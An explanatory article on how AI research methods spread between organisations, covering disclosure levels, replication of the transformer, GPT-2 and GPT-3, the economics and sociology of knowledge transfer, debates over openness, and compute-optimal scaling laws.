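# How published AI research becomes working products, and how far developers can keep methods secret

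## What a paper discloses and what a rebuild still needs

Chatbots, image generators and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely largely on methods that universities and companies have described in research papers. Researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint, a version released before or without peer review. Companies also issue technical reports, which are their own unreviewed descriptions of a system. Other organisations use these documents and pay to train their own systems. This has happened at scale since about 2012, and during that time some developers have withheld some or all of what they know. How much a reader can rebuild from a paper and how long a developer can keep a method secret both depend on what goes into making a model.

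### How developers make a model

These models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start from a design, or architecture, which sets what the steps are and how they connect. They also collect data, which for a language model is text that software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise at first.

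Training then proceeds in a loop. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the true token a low probability. Writing θ for all the weights together, the loss over a text of T tokens is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens; θ).

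The program works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a small step in that direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The size of the step, η, is the learning rate. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training. Other hyperparameters are the number of layers in the network and the batch size, which is the amount of text the program handles per step. Developers use more elaborate versions of the update rule, but the loop is the same. After many thousands of steps they save the weights, and anyone with a copy can then run the model without repeating the training.

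The main cost is training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. Developers also use compute to test settings before the final run, and some runs fail because of faults. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of nine case studies from 2022, Ben Cottier estimated that trial and error raised GPT-3's compute cost to about four times that of the final run.

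### Levels of disclosure

Authors can describe a model at several levels of detail. The table shows what each level gives a reader who wants to rebuild the system, which here means training a comparable one without the original weights.

| What the authors disclose | What a reader can do with it | What the reader must still buy or learn |
|---|---|---|
| The idea: this kind of system works, and roughly why | Commit staff and money to the same direction | The design itself and everything below |
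| The equations: architecture, loss and training steps | Write a program and train a small version | Settings that work at full size, efficient code, data, chips |
| The hyperparameters | Begin a full-size run with little or no search for settings | Code, data, chips, staff who can rescue a failing run |
| The training code | Follow the same procedure, including steps the paper omits | Data, chips, the skill to adapt the code to other machines |
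| The training data | Train on the same examples | Chips and experienced staff |
| The weights | Run the model, or adapt it with a little further training | Machines to run it on; the method, if the authors kept that back |

Developers can disclose the items in these rows in any order. A company can publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model, and keep the data and training code secret. It can also explain a training procedure in detail without releasing the weights. Cottier found that the developers in all nine of his cases had published the architecture, the hyperparameters and details of the training process, but had released code, data and weights much less often.

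He also tried to estimate the value of some of the levels. He estimated that full disclosure of the hyperparameters saves someone replicating a model like GPT-3 about 8% of the total compute cost, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, copied its settings from the GPT-3 paper and saved perhaps a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but it delayed Meta, which had more money and staff, by only about two weeks. Trouble getting and processing enough training data delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks.

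By comparison, an equation can be very valuable. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data, so developers can choose the best balance between the two before they pay for training. By Cottier's estimate, the scaling laws that Google-owned DeepMind published in 2022 cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. That saves far more compute than a full list of hyperparameters does, and the formula takes up only a few lines of a paper. The individual figures are not very reliable, because they are one researcher's judgements, many with intervals that span a factor of ten, and they come from language models of 2020 to 2022. The ordering seems more reliable. Cottier himself ranked algorithmic insights as the most consequential thing a developer can publish and training code as the least.

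The idea alone may matter most to the best-funded readers. Cottier argued that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3, and that they lacked only the insight that such a model was so useful and the gains from scaling so predictable. A developer reveals much of that insight when it demonstrates a product, whether or not it writes a paper.

A developer who has a model's weights can run it without training it. Stored at 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill about 350 gigabytes. The best AI chips of 2022 held 80 gigabytes each, so running such a model takes several chips, but this is still far less expensive than training one. Rethink Priorities estimated that a day's use of BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, would take $240 of compute and generate 150 million words. The operator would also need roughly three months' work from one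 very good computer science graduate. Having the weights would not, however, give the operator the knowledge to train the next model.

### How a method or model reaches another organisation

Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean an organisation acquiring a trained model, dataset, piece of code or algorithmic insight that another already has. He studied four ways this happens.

- Open publication: the original developers make the thing public, or allow someone else to.
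- Replication: another group trains a model with an identical architecture from random weights, and its scores differ from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks (standard tests).
- Incremental research: a group makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery, or independent rediscovery: two groups arrive at the same idea or result on their own.

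Cottier concedes that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and replication is rare under such a strict definition. A company that could copy a rival's model exactly usually has better uses for the money. If it changes the design a little, it may get a better model, or one that works in another language, and it can present the result as new. Counting only faithful copies therefore misses most of the spread; for models like GPT-3, incremental research was the main route until the spring of 2022.

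The list omits leaks and espionage because Cottier saw no sign that they had played a part by then. It also omits the hiring of a rival's staff, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, copying its behaviour without needing the method.

These routes also reinforce one another. Cottier calls the process a diffusion cascade: as tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method spread, the main model becomes easier to rebuild, even if its developer releases nothing more. For example, OpenAI did not publish the programs it used to train GPT-3. But the chip maker Nvidia had put its own code for training large language models, Megatron-LM, online in 2019, and in 2021 researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere described how to spread one model across thousands of processors. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on that code. Withholding its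 programs delayed OpenAI's competitors somewhat, but could not stop a third party from publishing a substitute. A developer who wants to slow a cascade must therefore also consider what others publish, most of which it cannot control.

### Cheap to copy, hard to absorb

Economists and sociologists were debating how knowledge spreads long before large neural networks existed. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave reasons to expect it to spread easily. Research is expensive and its outcome is uncertain, but passing on the result often costs very little. This makes information hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. If they do pay, they can reproduce it and undercut the seller.

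Keeping the information inside the firm does not fully solve the problem either. In Arrow's view, any productive use of the information is bound to reveal at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents give only limited protection, because it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins. He gives the example of a metal found to resist high heat. A second inventor who hears of this and starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, though he has copied nothing. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that sees a rival's product perform well and starts looking for a way to do the same.

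Arrow concluded that private firms will spend too little on research, especially basic research, because they cannot capture the returns. His premises matter more than his conclusion for understanding how methods spread. If they hold for AI, a competitor should be able to adopt a published method for little more than the cost of using it, and a secret method should leak through the product and the staff.

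Even so, a reader may not get much from a paper. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm needs prior knowledge of a field to use what others find there. They defined absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They drew on studies of individual learning, including an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal. They also cited earlier research showing that firms that do their own research and development make better use of outside information.

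A firm without a laboratory may still be able to absorb some outside research. Cohen and Levinthal allow that firms also build this capacity through manufacturing experience or by sending staff for technical training. Hiring one expert to read the literature may not be enough, however, because colleagues need some background to understand what the expert tells them. Cohen and Levinthal add that the capacity accumulates, so a firm that stays out of a field early on may be unable to enter later. This gives a company a reason to pay for research even where it could read everyone else's for free, which tempers Arrow's pessimism about private research spending. It also means that using a published method depends on years of earlier work that the paper doesn't describe.

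The strongest evidence against the view that papers suffice comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968, kept it under military classification for two years, and announced it in early 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed its spread by interviewing people at the seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five in North America. Money was no obstacle, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried.

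The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long stay. Two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser failed. Collins explained this by tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but do not, or cannot, write down. Looking back in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture.

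Besides tacit knowledge, the articles lacked details that their authors had left out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for others to repeat it. Scientists who received visitors answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In other cases the source laboratory was mistaken about what mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, but a laboratory that tried to comply could not manage it. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

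For AI, it matters which of these explanations accounts for more of the problem, because fuller papers or published code would help if authors are withholding details, but not if nobody has put the knowledge into words. Collins had picked a new field in which few people had yet learned the craft, and he was careful not to claim that building from documents was impossible. One later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to work from it, though the laboratory had begun by phoning the authors.

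Unlike a laser, a program can be copied exactly, and the copy contains many of the small choices that a written description leaves out. But training a large model means keeping many processors busy for weeks and working out why a run has gone wrong, which is much more like the work in Collins's laboratories than like reading a formula. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more to build a model like GPT-3. He also thought a bigger compute budget could make up for some missing skill, since a team with more money can afford more failed attempts.

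### Two claims about published and secret methods

Two claims about AI follow from these ideas, and the history of the field since 2012 offers ways to test both.

One claim is that an organisation that can pay for chips and staff can rebuild a system from its public description. Arrow's reasoning supports this. Cohen and Levinthal would add that the organisation must already do research in the area, and the laboratories Collins studied had both money and research experience and still failed without personal contact. A rebuild supports the claim only if the team worked from public material. If the team hired or got help from people on the original project, the paper may have contributed little. Failures by well-funded groups count against the claim, but they are harder to find because few organisations announce them. The standard of success also matters, because building a system that roughly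 resembles the original is much easier than building one that matches it on every test.

The other claim is that public research limits how long one developer can keep a method secret, because competitors draw on the same published work and sooner or later one of them takes the same next step. The TEA laser gives this some support. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the device, although the simpler version seems never to have occurred to them. But secrets also end when an engineer changes employer, someone leaks a document, or a rival learns from the product's behaviour. Those cases aren't evidence about public research, so we need to know how each secret ended as well as when. Even a careful study will be biased toward secrets that came out, because outsiders can't count the ones that were kept.

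A secret begins when the developer has the method working, which can be long before the announcement, so publication dates can mislead. DeepMind finished Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, in December 2020 and published the paper a year later. Cottier estimates that it could have published about nine months earlier. DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3, although the two papers appeared nineteen months apart.

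## 2012–2019: companies publish, and the transformer spreads

In the 2010s companies published much of the research that other organisations used to build AI systems. This is odd on Arrow's reasoning, because publishing helps competitors. The large AI companies were also going against a trend in American business. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, and that companies in many industries published fewer scientific papers.

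### Why companies published

In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg published *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* According to AcaWiki's summary, he saw such research as a very long-term investment, which suits established firms that can wait for a return. He added that firms sometimes make basic discoveries by accident while working on something practical, and that the best way to stay in touch with a research community may be to take part in it.

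A firm could do all of this and still keep its results to itself. In *Published papers, tacit competencies and corporate management*, Diana Hicks (1995) argued that publishing helps companies join the informal exchange of knowledge among scientists and engineers, who share with people who have something to offer in return. A paper signals that a company has tacit knowledge beyond what it has printed, and builds the technical reputation it needs to take part. If she is right, a company can gain from a paper even when the paper gives competitors some help.

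AI companies also needed to recruit researchers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used a neural network to win ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. Google bought their three-person company the next year. Most of the people who could do this work were academics who wanted to keep publishing. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, writes that companies attracted them by offering higher pay and promising to let them publish.

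Sam Work heard much the same from twelve machine-learning researchers in universities and companies, interviewed for a 2016 master's dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*. They understood that companies let staff publish to attract other researchers and to look up to date. One said their employer paid a bonus for papers. A few said a company could delay a paper but would not stop it. Researchers criticised Apple for publishing nothing, and many took its silence to mean that its research had not got very far. Work found the interviewees through one another, so they do not represent the whole field, but their account fits evidence from other sciences. One study of job offers found that scientists may accept about 20% less pay for the freedom to do and publish their own research.

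The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017), which studied 4,736 listed US firms from 1980 to 2006 and checked whose patents cited each firm's papers. Firms published more when their own inventors used the research and less when close competitors did. One citation from inside the firm raised later publication as much as four from outside lowered it. Arora and colleagues doubt that firms do research mainly for recruitment or reputation, because a firm with those aims should welcome others building on its papers. Their data predate this period, and they use papers to measure research, so it is hard to separate the decision to do research from the decision to publish it. Google could benefit both ways, through recruitment and reputation and by using better language models in its own translation and search products. Still, the finding suggests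 that a company will publish less once competitors start turning its papers into rival products.

By the end of the decade companies had a large share of the field. *Study*, an article by Brian Eastwood for MIT's business school, summarises research that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. About 70% of people with a new doctorate in AI were going into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. Companies were producing 96% of the largest models, but only 38% of papers at the leading AI conferences in 2020 had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000. Universities were still involved in most published research, but companies had become the main source of papers on the systems that cost most to train.

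*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) compared a decade of corporate and university work and found that the corporate papers had significantly higher impact. Companies' hiring of successful academics explains some of the difference. But there is evidence that scientists' citations rise at first after they move to a company, so the companies' data and computers probably contributed too.

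### The transformer

The most important of these company papers, Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all the large language models that followed. The team designed it for translation, where most systems at the time used recurrent networks. These read a sentence one token at a time and update an internal state at each step. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so adding processors does little to speed up reading a sentence. A transformer layer instead compares every token with every other token at once.

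Each token enters a layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by three learned tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each token influences each other token, and the values carry the information that passes between them. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of each query with each key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of that row's exponentials, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1.

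Suppose the tokens are "the", "river" and "bank", dₖ is 4, and the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys and values below are invented for the example. A real model computes them using tables it has learned.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
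| bank | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |

The output for "bank" is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1), which equals (0.67, 0.24). Most of it comes from "river", so later layers can treat this bank as the side of a river. The layer does the same calculation for the other two tokens at the same time.

Without the division by √dₖ, "river" would get a weight of 0.87 in this example, and the effect grows with longer keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so with keys of length 64, scores of 8 or −8 would be common. The softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes to the model's weights would hardly alter the result, so the training program would have little information about how to adjust them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled dot products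 had done badly with long keys.

The full design runs eight of these calculations side by side in each attention layer, each with its own learned tables, and joins the results. Each token's vector then passes through a small two-step network. Attention ignores word order, so the model adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. One stack of layers, the encoder, processes the source sentence. A second stack, the decoder, produces the translation one token at a time. During training the decoder receives the whole correct translation, so the program sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero and prevents the model from using them.

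### What the paper disclosed and left out

Vaswani and colleagues gave readers nearly every setting. The main ones are in this table.

| Setting | Base model | Big model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in each stack | 6 | 6 |
| Length of each token's vector | 512 | 1,024 |
| Width of the small network's inner layer | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Parallel attention calculations | 8 | 16 |
| Total weights | 65 million | 213 million |
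| Training steps | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Time on eight Nvidia P100 chips | 12 hours | 3.5 days |

"Attention Is All You Need" named the public translation datasets used for training, which contained 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs, and said that each batch held about 25,000 tokens in each language. It gave the settings for the Adam optimiser (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, ε = 10⁻⁹) and a formula for the learning rate, which rises for 4,000 steps, to about 0.0007 for the base model, and then falls. It also linked to the training code.

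"Attention Is All You Need" also reported experiments with altered versions of the model. These may have helped people rebuild it as much as the published settings did, because they showed which parts of the design to copy carefully and which could be changed freely. Using one attention calculation instead of eight lowered the model's score by 0.9 points on BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with human ones. Replacing the sines and cosines with learned position vectors made almost no difference.

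"Attention Is All You Need" mainly leaves out how much work and computing it took to reach the final model. According to a note on contributions, one of the eight researchers tested "countless model variants", but the compute figures cover only the final runs, and few of the unsuccessful variants appear. The paper doesn't explain how to choose the weights' random starting values. It also gives two different English–French scores, 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the text.

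Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, tested the description by rebuilding the model line by line in *The Annotated Transformer* (2018). He found the paper very clearly written but reported a common view that the model was "quite difficult to implement correctly". He published his version, which took about 400 lines of code. Newcomers could then copy a working program with an explanation beside each part, so they needed less of the personal contact that Collins's laser builders depended on.

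Any university department could have paid for the big model's final training run. It took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 13,000 times fewer than GPT-3's. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that renting the computing for such a run would cost about $300 to $1,000.

### GPT and BERT

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, put the design to a different use within a year. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (June 2018), by Alec Radford and colleagues, described GPT, which dropped the encoder and kept a decoder of 12 layers with about 117 million weights. It followed a decoder-only variant that Google researchers had published a few months earlier. The OpenAI team trained GPT to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further on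 each task, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. OpenAI released the weights and said the main training run took a month on eight chips.

In October 2018, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced a different version of the transformer in *BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding*. They kept the encoder and dropped the decoder. A model that predicts the next token can use only the words before it, and they wanted one that used the words on both sides. So they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to fill them in. They made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT to allow a direct comparison. The larger one had 340 million weights and trained for four days on 64 of Google's own chips. Google published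 the code and the weights, and a year later it was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

Facebook then rebuilt and improved BERT using the method its rival Google had published. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Yinhan Liu and colleagues repeated the training with different settings and more text, and concluded that Google had trained the original for far too short a time. Their version matched or beat the results of every model published since BERT. RoBERTa would hardly count as a replication under Cottier's strict definition, because it performed better than the original.

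These cases are good evidence that a well-funded group can rebuild a method from public descriptions. None of GPT's four authors had worked on the transformer paper. One of them, Sutskever, had worked at Google, so OpenAI had people who knew how Google worked, but he left in 2015, well before the transformer existed. The groups also had the prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal considered necessary, so the cases are much weaker evidence about whether an outsider to the field could have done the same.

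### What Google's patent prevented

Google filed for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before the preprint appeared, and the US patent office granted it in October 2019. Competitors had by then been using the design for more than a year, and they kept using it afterward. Google is not publicly known to have sued any of them over the patent.

The first claim of Google's transformer patent covers a system with both an encoder and a decoder. GPT has no encoder and BERT has no decoder, so a competitor building either kind of model could argue that the claim did not apply. That argument did not offer complete protection, because Google later obtained a separate patent on a decoder-only design. Google had also released its transformer code under the Apache licence, which permits users of that code to use the contributor's relevant patents, but someone who wrote a transformer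 from scratch could not rely on that permission.

The patent did allow Google to countersue if a competitor sued it first. The preprint also protected Google, since nobody can validly patent what is already public. Some economists have modelled a bargain in which firms let their scientists publish, pay them less in return, and rely on patents to stop rivals from benefiting. Google's patent did not stop rivals from benefiting from the work its scientists published.

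### GPT-2: a published method with withheld weights

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with more than ten times as many weights as GPT. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Radford and colleagues described the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, but OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights.

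OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the results, but said that delaying the release of the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

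The GPT-2 paper was less complete than the transformer paper. It gave the model's four sizes, the changes to its design, the batch size and the method for building the dataset, which was the text of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. It did not give the learning rates, the hardware or the training time. Strubell and colleagues found the hardware and training time in a Reddit comment by OpenAI's researchers, and used them to estimate that the main run cost $13,000 to $43,000.

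Other groups soon built models similar to GPT-2. In May Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They had trained Grover, a model of the same size and almost the same design, to write fake news articles so that they could study how to detect them. They put the training cost at about $25,000 and released their code. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2. He planned to release his model but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. Tests showed that it performed far worse than the original.

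Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, succeeded on 22 August. They adapted Grover's code, kept most of its hyperparameters, and collected their own web pages using OpenAI's method. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided free as research credits. On most of the tests they ran, their model's perplexity was close to the original's, though they did not claim an exact copy. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower figure means better predictions. They put the weights online for anyone to download.

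So the public had a comparable model about six months after the announcement, and eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own. The two graduates had far less money and far fewer staff than OpenAI, but they had a published design, a recipe for the data, and a working program that a third party had released for its own reasons. Because OpenAI withheld the weights, the graduates had to pay for training, which was a small barrier at 2019 prices.

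Withholding GPT-2 still kept the full-size model from the public for several months, because others who could have released one chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had publicly released a full-size version. That kind of restraint can last only until one capable group disagrees. GPT-2 also provides little evidence about how long a method can stay secret, because OpenAI had published the method.

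### Arguments over openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered how publication might affect competition in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly good in the short run, because more people could benefit from an idea at once, at no extra cost. He worried about the period when someone is close to building very powerful AI. Openness about science and source code would probably speed up progress and help followers catch up with the leader. A leader that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but one that is only two months ahead has to skip the tests or risk losing.

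He therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques and being open about one's goals were likely to be good in both the short and long run, but he was much less sure about sharing code, science and information about capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger rose with the number of teams and with how much they knew about each other's capabilities.

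Bostrom gave some of the counterarguments himself. Openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise a powerful technology, and it lets outsiders work on safety. Faster progress may also benefit people alive now, even if later generations would prefer more caution. Another reply is that secrecy protects a lead only if the lead consists of knowledge, so a company that is ahead because it has more chips loses less by publishing. Secrecy also gains a company little if its competitors are about to find the same idea. The events of 2017 to 2019 support Bostrom's premise that openness narrows leads more than they support these replies. Google published the transformer, and within a year a much smaller laboratory had used it to beat the best results on several language tasks. Nobody was yet close, however, to the kind of system Bostrom was worried about.

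The GPT-2 dispute was about whether publishing a system helps people who misuse it more than those who defend against them. Critics of OpenAI often argued that publication helps defenders. Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient in February 2019, asked OpenAI to release the model and compared it to Photoshop, which had taught the public that photographs can be faked. Zellers and colleagues had experimental support for a similar view, that defenders need access to a strong generator. They found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, telling them from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next best detector they tried.

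Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe replied to this argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They thought AI researchers had borrowed it from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence because the software's maker can write a fix and send it to every user. For any piece of research, they proposed asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. They also proposed asking whether defenders will put resources into finding a countermeasure, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. A software patch is an effective countermeasure and easy to distribute, but there may be no such fix for a weakness in how people judge what they read.

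Attackers could have obtained a model comparable to GPT-2 within months, which weakens the case for withholding it. But the countermeasures were also weak. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that its detector caught about 95% of the text GPT-2 produced, and said that this was not good enough to rely on alone. For example, if one post in a hundred came from GPT-2 and the detector were also right about 95% of human posts, it would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495.

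OpenAI also said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was reassuring about GPT-2 but a poor guide to more capable models. The same announcement reported that people found the full model's writing slightly more convincing than that of the smaller versions. When OpenAI described GPT-3 the following year, it published most of the method again but did not release the weights.

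## 2020–2022: rebuilding GPT-3 from its paper

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, such as some translated sentences, it could often do the task without further training. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, which let customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's machines. Anyone who wanted their own model had to train it, which this time cost millions of dollars. Before asking for that much money, a team had to know how large a model to train, on how much text, and how good the result was likely to be.

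### Turning a method into a budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by OpenAI's researchers in January 2020, offered a way to answer those questions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the dataset or the compute grows. A developer can therefore use small runs to predict roughly how well a large one will do. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95, provided there is enough text. The model's shape mattered much less than its size, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. Someone rebuilding a model from a paper can therefore guess its shape wrong without raising the loss much.

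Kaplan and colleagues also derived the rule of six operations per weight per token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all. For N weights and D tokens, the compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this advice, as it was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, although Gopher was larger, with 280 billion weights.

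The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 models that DeepMind had trained, with 70 million to 16 billion weights. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

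To find the best split of a budget, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point a 1% larger model would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text would, so there is nothing to gain by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for the best size and the best amount of text gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

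If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half, and a developer with ten times the compute should increase both model size and training text by about 3.2 times. The best ratio of tokens to weights would then be the same at every compute budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. α and β are close enough that this is roughly true, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

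Hoffmann and colleagues checked this in two other ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine compute budgets. These methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.46 from the formula and 0.73 in the earlier OpenAI work.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, mostly above 500 million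 weights, while many of the models in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million.

DeepMind then tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

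Other researchers have since found problems with the formula, though the advice to use more text has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat the fit from partly reconstructed data. The published constants did not fit those data well, but a new fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits DeepMind's own runs well but predicts loss less accurately as runs grow beyond that range. The formula is therefore safer for choosing a ratio of tokens to weights than for predicting a particular loss. The ratio also minimises only the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run.

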